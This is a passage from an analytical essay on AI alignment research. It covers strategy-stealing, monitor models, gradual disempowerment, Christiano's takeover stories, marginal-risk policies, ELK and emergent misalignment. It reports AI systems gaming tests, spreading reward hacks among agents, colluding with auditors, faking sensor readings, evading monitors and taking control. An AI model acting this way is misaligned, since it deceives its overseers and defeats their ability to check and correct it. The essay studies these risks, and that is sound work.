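Coordination is a partial exception, because AIs with explicit goals might write down a compromise between their goals and act as a single agent, while humans who haven't decided what they want would struggle to do the same. Tests with many AIs could reveal some of this difference. Christiano thought humans had decent substitutes, such as dividing the proceeds of a joint project or holding a lottery for control of them. He also mentioned that humanity might exert influence through simulated civilizations, but he saw no particular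 reason why that would favor unaligned AI.

The eleventh failure he lists is that people care about things other than the distant future. If an AI devotes all its resources to long-term influence and humans devote a tenth of theirs, he would not be surprised if the AI ended up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. He calls this a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic picture, and suggests that the majority might recover the lost influence by taxing savers.

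### What happens when the AI saves more

Wei Dai wasn't sure that the advantage would come only once, and simple arithmetic supports his doubt. Suppose that human and AI investments both earn 10% a year. The unaligned AI reinvests everything, while humans spend half of their earnings on living well. The AI's resources then grow 10% a year and the humans' grow 5%. After t years, the ratio of AI resources to human resources is

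(1/99) × (1.10/1.05)ᵗ

The two are equal when t = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05), or about 99 years.

| Years | Unaligned AI's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 9% |
| 99 | 50% |
| 150 | 92% |
| 200 | 99% |

Humans would be about 125 times richer after 99 years than at the start, so they might not feel that anything had gone wrong. A capability test would not reveal a problem either, because both sides' AIs earn the same return from the same resources and the overhead is exactly 1 throughout.

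The timing depends heavily on the growth rates. If the AI's resources grew 6% a year and the humans' grew 5%, the AI would need about 485 years to hold half of the combined total. With growth rates of 100% and 50%, it would need only 16 years.

People also differ in how much they save. If the owners of 1% of human resources reinvested everything, they would keep pace with the AI. In the long run, those savers and the AI would each own about half of everything. That is much better for humanity than losing nearly everything, but humanity's share would still be far below 99%. A tax that took half of the AI's returns would solve the problem by holding the AI's growth to 5% and its share to 1%, but humans would have to remain able to collect the tax from an AI that might prefer not to pay.

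### Whether a deferential AI can copy long-term plans

Dai's objection that corrigible AI acts on its users' mistakes is also relevant to whether such an AI could copy its rivals' strategies. In the comments on Christiano's post, he counted people's inability to understand complex strategies among those mistakes. An unaligned AI can follow a complex plan for decades, but an AI that respects its user's limits can't use a plan that the user doesn't understand. Dai thought this tension between deference and long-term success underlay many of the eleven failures. He objected to treating strategy-stealing as the default before anyone had described what a human and an AI would do when they "steal" a strategy.

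Christiano's answer, that the AI should follow what users would want on reflection, also covers resources whose value the users can't see. The AI they finally deploy would learn from a still smarter AI, whose estimates of what resources are worth would reflect everything that unaligned AIs know about it. If a rival would stockpile some mineral because it will be valuable in 50 years, the aligned AI should value the mineral just as highly and buy it too.

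Another commenter, riceissa, distinguished between understanding a plan and evaluating it. A person has to follow the reasons for a plan to understand it, but can evaluate it with just a procedure for judging those reasons, perhaps with help from other AIs. An AI restricted to plans that people understand couldn't copy a superhuman strategy, but one restricted to plans they can evaluate might be able to.

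Christiano's reply therefore seems sound for gathering resources, if the evaluation works. That is a demanding condition, because the owner has to be able to find out whether the influence really remains theirs. This is the SmartVault problem with a fortune in place of the diamond. His reply also doesn't help with strategies that people would still reject after evaluating them correctly, such as ruthless ones.

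Dai suggested that strategy-stealing is better described as a goal than an assumption. Working toward it makes sense only if it isn't too hard to achieve and a proportional share of influence would give people most of what they really want. Otherwise, researchers might do better to help governments prevent unaligned AI from arising. Christiano agreed that the research goal could use a better name. He had meant the phrase as a premise for arguments of the form "if strategy-stealing holds, this AI leads to an acceptable outcome".

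### An AI that serves some goals better than others

So far, the assumption has concerned a contest between humans and unaligned AI. In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing* (2020), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger applies the idea to a single AI or training method. He calls a training method compatible with strategy-stealing if it produces AI that is about equally good at pursuing any of the goals people might give it.

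To make this precise, he measures how strongly a model optimizes for a goal. Imagine ranking all possible courses of action by how well they serve the goal, then choosing at random from the top fraction q. Let q* be the smallest fraction for which this random choice does at least as well as the model. The model's optimization power is

−log₂ q*

A model has 10 bits of optimization power if it does as well as a random choice from the top 1/1,024 of courses of action, with simple ones given more weight than complicated ones. A training method passes Hubinger's test if the standard deviation of the model's optimization power is small across all the goals people might want AI to pursue.

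His example is Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, with an AI that sincerely tries to do whatever Pichai asks. Pichai wants Google to make money, and he presumably also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. Profit is easier to measure than the state of the world. If the AI is much better at increasing profit than at serving his other values, Pichai may give it a great deal of power to do so without noticing that those values are losing out. Or he may notice but feel unable to stop because competitors use similar systems.

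A comparison with the unaligned benchmark can miss an imbalance in how well an AI pursues different goals. Suppose the aligned design and the benchmark both have 20 bits of optimization power for making money but only 10 bits for improving the world. Each would do as well as the best of a million courses of action at making money, but only as well as the best of a thousand at improving the world. The aligned design is perfectly competitive because it matches the benchmark on both goals, so the comparison doesn't reveal the imbalance they share. To detect it, researchers would have to compare the design's performance on one goal with its performance on the other.

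Hubinger's version is useful even if one AI or many nearly identical ones run most of the world and there is no unaligned rival to copy. But it is much harder to apply than the formula suggests, because nobody can list every course of action open to a company, let alone rank them by how good they would be for the world. Values that are difficult to measure in training will also be just as difficult to measure in the test.

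### Values that are a handicap in themselves

In 2019, Christiano concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on, as long as people also study how it could fail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in his talk *Can goodness compete?*, is less comfortable with the assumption. He accepts that human workers won't be able to compete with advanced AI, but points out that human values might still do well if very capable AIs worked on their behalf. He then supposes that aligning AI requires no extra resources and asks whether good values would still be at a disadvantage.

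Carlsmith worries most about what he calls "locust-like" values. An AI that wants paperclips gathers resources to use later, so someone with better values can copy its strategy until it starts making paperclips. An AI with locust-like values wants only to grow and consume, and might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy would not copy that strategy, because nothing would be left.

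Carlsmith separates this from an arms race, in which all sides would prefer to spend less and could gain by agreeing to. A locust has no reason to agree, since it likes burning resources and building weapons. He isn't sure how much of an advantage a locust would have, because that depends on the physics of space travel and on whether defense is easier than attack. He also lists more familiar handicaps. An AI that won't lie, or that stops to consider whether its methods cause suffering, may lose to one without such scruples.

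The obvious remedy is to stop anyone from creating such values, or at least to keep them from growing powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of this, but it frightens him because a government strong enough to control which values can exist could become totalitarian or stop all progress. His locusts are an extreme case and might never arise. The point about scruples doesn't depend on them, and it shows that an overhead of 1 doesn't by itself give good values an equal chance.

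Mohseni studies the same pressure among ordinary AI systems, using a model in which variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share xₐ for humans, and misaligned variants leave nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and then take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread whenever

σq < xₐ

Suppose aligned AIs leave 10% of their resources to humans. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 30% of the resources of each one they catch, the expected penalty is 15%, and misaligned variants die out. If monitors catch only 30% of the variants, the expected penalty falls to 9%, and misaligned variants spread.

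The danger is greater if the monitors are AIs from the same population, because misaligned monitors don't report anyone. In this example, with a 50% detection rate at the start, misaligned variants die out if they make up less than a third of the population and take over if they make up more. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

Growth in the model depends only on what the AIs keep, so whatever they leave to humans doesn't help them compete. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, humans could leave most of their share invested and let aligned AIs use it, which would remove much of the disadvantage. But humans would have to wait until the competition ended to spend it, and trust the AIs to hand it over then.

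## Harms from deployment and from society at large

Comparing an aligned AI design with its unaligned benchmark means giving both systems the same job and looking for differences. Even a flawless comparison can't reveal who will own the system, what they will ask it to do, or how many other systems will be running at the same time, because these facts aren't part of either design.

Suppose a thief buys the SmartVault's AI, which reports honestly, accepts correction and costs only 1% more than the benchmark. The thief tells it to plan a burglary of somebody else's vault, and it does. This is misuse, but the AI is still aligned by Christiano's definition. Developers can train a model to refuse such requests, but doing so doesn't improve its result on the paper test. Refusals may even worsen the result, because a benchmark that never refuses is more useful to some customers.

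A few people could also use obedient AI to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. An automated army removes that check. In this case, better alignment with the commander makes things worse, because an unreliable army might make a would-be dictator hesitate.

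Structural harm comes from interactions among many AI systems, firms and states, without any single system malfunctioning. Suppose 100 companies each have a person approve large decisions. Dropping that step saves a company $1 million a year but causes $2 million of damage, spread evenly over all 100. The company bears only $20,000 of that damage, so it gains $980,000 by dropping the step, whatever the others do. If all 100 drop it, each saves $1 million but suffers $2 million of damage, leaving it $1 million worse off. An AI that honestly advises one company about its own profits will recommend dropping the step. The unaligned benchmark will recommend the same, so comparing the two does not reveal the harm.

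In this example, nobody's AI is misaligned. It is less clear whether the best-known arguments about structural harm depend on misalignment, and much of the debate is about whether they would still hold if every AI did what its owner wanted.

### Getting what can be measured

Christiano himself made one of these arguments in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), which starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is harder to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase wealth on paper than real control over resources.

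Machine learning widens the gap because it can try an enormous number of strategies against any measurable target. Companies get better at making profits, eventually by manipulating customers and regulators. Police forces get better at reducing complaints, eventually by suppressing them. For a while people notice and choose better measures. But as the world becomes more complicated, choosing measures becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people hand that job to systems that learn by trial and error against some other measure. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they do get richer for a while. A country that stops using these systems will fall behind economically and militarily.

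The 2026 experiments in which AI was more persuasive than expert humans support the first step, but they can't show whether institutions would fail to adapt, which is the more important step.

One reviewer who found the 2019 essay compelling agreed with commenters that it was light on concrete details. Christiano supplied more in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which assumes AI roughly like the unaligned benchmark. In the story, a financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city if they can corrupt communications to make everything look fine. People fix each problem with penalties, satellites and more cameras, but eventually the machines that maintain the cameras are too complicated to check. Auditors trained to be skeptical always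 report a problem while others never do, and nobody can tell which to believe. In the end, the machines take over the sensors and make them show that all is well.

The ending of Christiano's story is the SmartVault theft on the scale of a civilization, and a breaker could find it by thinking about a single system. Christiano seems to see it that way too, since he introduced the 2019 problems as the most important ones "if we fail to solve intent alignment". So the ending isn't really a gap in the paper test. The earlier, milder stage is more of a gap, because an aligned design and its benchmark could share the bias toward profit in Hubinger's example of Google's chief executive without either deceiving anyone.

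Christiano didn't offer the 2021 story as a forecast. In it, alignment is harder than he expects, and the outcome is worse than he expects even though society copes better. The world goes from slightly strange to unrecognizable in about three years. He guessed that this would really take 3 to 30 years, and thought a much slower pace would make the story much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

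### Production that no one controls

The AI researcher Andrew Critch puts more of the blame on competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines software that recommends business decisions so well that managers can automate most of their own jobs. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other, in materials, construction, power and robots, until together they can operate without outside input. They replace their human workers and give them generous severance pay.

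Critch calls this network the production web. It sells people excellent goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to stop. Consumers are better off, which is the test antitrust law applies. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies' factories, which are well defended. The companies then gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

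Critch retells the story with engineers automating their jobs before managers automate theirs, and again with banks that automate themselves instead of being bypassed. Each version ends the same way. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. In the production web, competition keeps the process going. If one company slows down, another takes its customers, so aligning or shutting down a single company's AI would not change the outcome.

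A second story involves two countries that each build a system to detect an attack and answer it with annihilation. One system malfunctions, and everyone dies. In another version, people decide whether to retaliate, but the faulty system misinforms them and everyone still dies. Comparing detectors could show which one gives fewer false alarms, and choosing the better one would help, but the comparison wouldn't evaluate the arrangement in which one false alarm is enough to end the world. Critch relates this to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call "structural risk", because the danger comes partly from distrust between the countries and the lack of any way to de-escalate.

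The companies in the production web story don't have aligned AI. Critch describes their real objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters left over from early training on business results. The story therefore doesn't show that competition would have the same effect if each company's AI served its owners. An aligned AI would tell shareholders that the oxygen they need was going to run out, which would give them a strong reason to agree with the other shareholders to stop.

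Critch wouldn't consider this a refutation. He thinks explanations in terms of agents and processes are compatible, like chemistry and biology, and that people probably need both to give AI the right preferences and to reduce competitive pressure. My example of the 100 companies partly supports him, because everyone can understand the loss and still need an agreement to avoid it. But an agreement to keep breathing should be much easier to reach than one to save $1 million. Critch also cites policy research which found that competition has sometimes produced a race to the top or the middle on safety, depending on the industry.

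### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think large institutions have served people until now partly because of voting, strikes and boycotts, but more because economies, cultures and states have always needed people to function. Consumer spending is about 70% of the US economy, and for over a century about 60% of national output has gone to pay for labor. Companies serve people because people have money, which they get mainly by working.

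Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people did the rest. AI might eventually do the rest too. Companies that kept people in charge would then lose to competitors that didn't, wages would fall, and people would matter less as customers.

Kulveit and colleagues expect similar changes in culture and government. Ideologies that ruined their followers have usually not lasted, because they needed living people to spread them. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, a harmful ideology no longer needs people to spread it. Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way.

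A remedy in one area can also weaken people's position in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, nobody has to starve, but citizens then rely on a state that no longer depends on them.

People could lose most of their economic influence even as living standards rise. Suppose the economy grew 20-fold while the share of income that people control fell from nearly all of it to 10%. People would be about twice as rich but would direct only a tenth of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. They conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent either outcome.

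Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) disputes the economic step, arguing that if people stop earning wages, the money goes by default to the owners of capital, who are human, rather than to AI systems. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them, and because AI systems can be copied cheaply, those wages might fall to the cost of computing power. Humans would then still pay for most culture. Davidson also doesn't see how the leaders of the strongest states and AI companies would lose power while truthful AI advisers were warning them about it. These leaders are few and would have strong reasons to coordinate.

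He therefore expects that most people would lose power to a few others. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

His objection seems strong against the claim that *all* humans would lose control, but it is less reassuring for people who live on wages, because losing influence to a few owners may not feel very different from losing it to machines. Comparing two AI designs would not reveal either outcome.

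Davidson also doubts that AI could remain for long good enough not to seek power but not good enough to look after people's interests, as the argument requires. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment at high speed, and he expects them either to make rapid progress or to be badly misaligned. Because the process is gradual, people could also study it and respond as it happened.

He then builds a stronger version of the argument, which he found more convincing than he had expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs. People who use slightly misaligned AI gain an advantage over their neighbors and adopt attitudes that justify using it, such as not caring what happens in 20 years. They prefer AI that flatters them and plays down bad news. Those who insist on the truth use less AI and own a shrinking share of the economy. No AI in this scenario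 seeks power, and truthful AI is available, but too few people want it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people can decline to walk through, and he expects protest, reversals and countries moving at different speeds. But he also thinks the expectation of advanced AI might by itself cause serious conflict, just as a rumor of bankruptcy can bring down a sound bank. If he is right, a smooth decline is less likely, though the total danger may not be any smaller.

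The historical evidence is mixed. Oil states give some support to the idea that governments neglect people they don't need. The stability of labor's share of income points the other way, or at least shows that a century of automation didn't start the process. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that no earlier machine could replace human thinking in general. That is true, but it also means we can't learn much from history about what happens when one does.

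### Cheating that spreads among agents

Researchers can't run an experiment on a whole economy, but they can observe how AI agents behave in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. Agents were instructed not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the bad test, or report the test. A cheating agent made its program return the wrong answer to pass it.

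When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then kept the model and the rule against cheating the same but put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's code and labeled it accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file contained only honest work.

In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the file:

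| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A developer who compared gpt-4.1 with gpt-5.6-terra before any cheat appeared would have concluded that gpt-4.1 was more honest, but the order reversed once there was a single cheat to copy. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the bad test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The ranking may depend on the setting, since another 2026 study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

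Some of what looks like a group effect comes from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid showed that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the instructions of team agents with an empty file, only 4 of 68 did. A developer could have discovered this part of the effect by testing one agent.

Catching cheats did not always stop them from spreading. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated anyway. Agents could still learn from rejected cheats, so Vaid suggests testing whether deleting them from the file would stop the spread. The result matters for plans that rely on AI to police AI. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) expects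 other AI systems to do most of the work of detecting and correcting bad AI behavior, in good futures as well as bad ones.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. After the same warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the file didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when the file showed that it had.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors. He planted one permanent cheater in each network, along with 64 honest agents. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, but only to 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Imitation may not explain all of that, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after merely seeing six honest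 teammates fail. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. But cheating did carry over when one agent solved two problems in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

All the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, and about four-fifths of the agents used the same model. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat himself. Real incidents are harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that used exploits suggested by other agents on a message board. The foundation says it isn't yet clear how strong this influence was, because an agent probably wouldn't have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

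Vaid's results don't quite fit the definition of structural harm, since each cheating agent broke its own instructions. But they show that testing agents individually can miss how they behave in a team. Developers can fix this by comparing a team built from the aligned design with a team built from the benchmark, though they would have to guess what kinds of teams customers will create.

### When each developer counts only what it adds

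Companies make a similar comparison when they decide whether to release a model. They consider its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what already exists, rather than the total risk. If a rival already sells a model that helps people build weapons, releasing a second one may add little risk.

The three leading American developers have all written some version of this reasoning into their safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 said that the company might lower its required safeguards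 in such a case because its own contribution to the risk would be small. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. It later dropped its pledge to pause because of a similar concern. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommends some measures for the whole industry and says that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them.

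The trouble is that every developer can reason this way at once. Suppose 20 developers each release a model that carries an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The twentieth developer raises the total risk from 17.4% to 18.2%, about 0.8 percentage points. It can truthfully say that its model makes little difference, and so could any of the others if it had come last. The marginal risk also shrinks as the total risk rises. With 100 such developers, the total would be 63%, and the hundredth would add less than 0.4 points.

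The risks may not be independent. If a terrorist needs only one capable model and all 20 are equally useful, the total risk might be 1% however many developers release one. The second model then adds no risk, and holding it back would achieve nothing unless the other developers held theirs back too. So marginal risk is the right number for a company that can't influence its rivals, but not for a government deciding whether the industry as a whole is safe enough, or for companies that could make an agreement.

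Marginal reasoning can also raise the level of risk over time, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next company's decision. If each new model could be 10% riskier than the last, a model would be 6.7 times as risky as the original after twenty such increases. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival would prevent this if every company adopted and honored it. A rule that let each company match the least careful one would keep standards at that company's level.

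### What alignment was supposed to cover

Defenders of Christiano's method can fairly answer that it was never meant to address these harms. In a 2019 talk, *Current Work in AI Alignment*, he treated alignment as one part of making AI go well, alongside making AI competent and coping with its effects on society. A test of alignment can be sound without covering the other parts. This defense works as long as nobody treats passing the test as evidence that a design is safe to release.

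In his 2021 AXRP interview with Filan, Christiano estimated that the possibility of failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20% worse in expectation, and said there can't be many losses of that size before nothing is left. He expected AI to speed up history so much that most later dangers would seem to be AI dangers, in the same sense that someone might blame a nuclear war on the industrial revolution. He thought of these as problems for a future civilization run largely by AI systems, which would be far more able to deal with them than people are today.

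He made an exception for dangers that arrive before AI is competent enough to help. Among these, he most feared that AI would change how people talk to each other and decide what they want. If that process went wrong, people would by then be content with the result, and nobody would be outside it to point out the mistake.

Aligned AI could help with some structural problems. In the 100-company example, AI advisers could show every owner the $1 million loss, draft an agreement to keep human approval, and check that everyone followed it. Davidson thinks truthful AI would make such agreements much easier, especially among a few states and companies that deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheating.

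But each company's adviser could also look for a way around the agreement, since cheating on it would still be worth $980,000. Two countries in an arms race could use AI diplomats to find a settlement, or to make threats that are harder to take back. We don't know whether conflicts like these become easier or harder to resolve when everyone gets smarter, and making each AI more faithful to its own side doesn't answer that question. This kind of help also doesn't protect anyone from the owner of an obedient army, because the owner's AI would be helping too.

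## Questions about generalization that paper counterexamples cannot settle

In the SmartVault, the direct translator and the human simulator answer every training question alike. Bayes' rule shows how little those answers reveal about which one the developer has. Let T be the hypothesis that training produced the direct translator, H the hypothesis that it produced the human simulator, and D the answers the developer has seen so far. Then

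P(H | D) / P(T | D) = [P(D | H) / P(D | T)] × [P(H) / P(T)]

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two hypotheses predict the answers. Both predict them perfectly, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The starting odds, P(H)/P(T), depend on how likely this kind of training is to produce one reporter rather than the other. If the human simulator had a 1% chance at the outset, it still has a 1% chance after a million easy questions, and the same is true if it started at 99%.

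The reporters disagree only on questions where humans are fooled, so the developer wouldn't know which answer is right. If the developer did know, a single such question would settle the matter.

The breaker can reject a method by telling one plausible story of how it fails, without estimating how likely that story is. The breaker therefore rejects a method that produces a human simulator 1% of the time just as readily as one that does so 99% of the time. Rejecting both makes sense while there is time to look for something better. But a developer about to deploy one of them most needs to know how often it produces a human simulator, and that can't be learned from the game.

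*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* turns the equal-fit argument into a theorem. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and gets every label right, but the AI later has to judge code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. An AI that learned which code is correct and an AI that learned what the engineer would say would do equally well in training. The paper proves that a training strategy indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in training may produce one that simulates the evaluator, even if the evaluator made no mistakes.

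The words "may" and "indifferent" limit what that statement means in practice. "May" gives no probability, and real training is unlikely to be "indifferent" because it finds some solutions more easily than others. If it finds honest reporters much more easily, the theorem is still true but poses little practical problem.

### What Christiano said about the remedies

The ELK report proposes several penalties that might make training favor the direct translator, including one on complicated reporters and another on slow ones. In the comments, a reader asked why combining several penalties should help, and imagined an AI whose concepts are so alien that predicting "the human says the diamond is still there" is easier than translating those concepts into human ones. A penalty on complexity would then favor the human simulator.

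Christiano found this plausible for complexity and, to a lesser extent, computation time. He had more confidence in penalties that push the reporter to reuse what the predictor has already computed. But he didn't think his methodology was "very well-equipped to answer most of these questions" about which remedies would help and when. He wanted messier reasoning that relied more on experiments once researchers gave up on the worst case.

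Christiano wanted many remedies mainly because a developer could train many reporters cheaply and stop if any of them reported tampering. Suppose each of ten reporters has an independent 30% chance of being honest. The chance that at least one is honest is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If the same fact about the predictor determines whether all ten are honest or none are, the chance stays at 30%. Christiano thought some of the methods fail for different reasons, which would help. But Knight and Leveson's students also worked separately, and their programs failed together far more often than they would have if the failures were independent.

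### Experiments with easy and hard questions

Christiano proposed a direct test in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. It sorts questions into a grid of six categories, trains a model to answer honestly in five, and checks whether the model also answers honestly in the sixth without being trained to. In the cases that matter most, nobody will be able to check the answers in the sixth category, but in an experiment about language, bilingual speakers can judge what the model says about syntax, definitions and tone.

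Most experiments of this kind withhold answers that the experimenters have. In 2023, OpenAI researchers introduced weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model labels data for a stronger one. The weak model stands in for humans supervising an AI more capable than themselves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes the aim as learning from unreliable supervision and still surpassing the supervisor.

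Other early work was encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models that answer truthfully when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and make systematic errors when "Bob" does. It trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on Alice's easy questions only. These probes could recover much of the truth about Bob's hard questions, even when the model's own answers were false. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that as few as ten easy examples could get a model to answer hard questions correctly. The widest gap it tested was between third-grade science and college-level questions. One possible explanation it offers is that models already represent truthfulness in a way that doesn't depend on difficulty.

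The benchmark in *New paper shows truthfulness & instruction-following don't generalize by default* collects 15 difficult shifts between training and test questions, and its results were less encouraging. The best technique beat a standard form of fine-tuning by only 8% and tied with it on the most extreme shifts.

Later studies have mostly added to the doubts. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated how hard each question in six datasets is for language models, using the results of thousands of models. In their formula, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

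1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty gets the question right half the time. They sorted each dataset into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighboring levels. As the gap widened the benefit shrank, and sometimes the trained model did worse than it had before training.

Kordi and colleagues also found that questions people consider hard are often not the ones models find hard. This makes their main result less relevant to ELK than it first appears, because the builder's "easy" questions are those that humans can check, and a question can be impossible for humans to check but easy for the AI. Also, a model that fails on a question it finds hard may not know the answer, in which case it isn't being dishonest.

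Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) came closer to the human simulator in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They gave a Llama model pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. In one version, the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Methods meant to pick out the correct solution did worse, because some picked the one the character agreed with instead. In another test, each statement had a factual rating and a political leaning. Most methods detected the political leaning, even when the prompt asked about the facts.

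Those tests covered methods trained on easy questions, methods that use no labels, and combinations of the two, and none was reliable. Canavan and colleagues also combined several predictors in the hope that one would find the truth, an approach similar to Christiano's plan to train many reporters, but this only partly helped.

Lie detectors have also had trouble generalizing. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies told by open-source models. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, these detectors barely beat models that had only received instructions, and larger models with instructions often did better than the trained detectors.

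These results make it hard to believe that training on easy questions reliably produces honesty on hard ones, but they don't show that networks tend to become human simulators. In several of the tests, the models relied on something else, such as politics, and a probe that reads political leaning fails differently from a reporter that models its owner's beliefs. No one has yet run the decisive experiment, which would need an AI that understands events no human can check and some other way to learn the truth about them.

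### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

A breaker can only reject a method for a failure that somebody has thought of. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a failure that surprised nearly everyone. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on exchanges in which an inexperienced user asks for code and the reply includes a security hole without disclosing it. Afterwards the model also behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It deceived people, gave malicious advice and, when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, listed leading Nazis.

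Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes that they found it by accident. Owain Evans, who led the work, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that he knows of no theory that predicted it. In a small survey, his group asked people to guess the outcome without telling them it was surprising, and the respondents did not expect it.

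The group then changed one thing at a time. The misalignment disappeared when the same exchanges contained secure code, and mostly disappeared when the user asked for insecure code, for instance to study it in a security class. So the vulnerability alone wasn't enough to cause the misalignment, which seemed to depend on the model harming somebody without their knowledge.

Evans's tentative explanation resembles the problem of the two reporters. In it, a language model plays an assistant with a certain personality. An assistant that is malicious in general fits the insecure code just as well as one that is malicious only when writing Python. But the text the model learned from earlier contains many thoroughly bad characters and hardly any who are kind and honest about everything except Python, so the model is more likely to adopt the first personality. If he is right, researchers found out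 by experiment which of two equally good fits a network learns, and in this case it was the more harmful one.

Narrow training on bad advice makes only some of a model's answers in other domains misaligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, one narrowly trained on bad medical advice, one on bad financial advice and one on bad sports advice. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its domain, eight times per question. The medical model's answers were misaligned 26.8% of the time, the financial model's 34.5% and the sports model's 27.3%.

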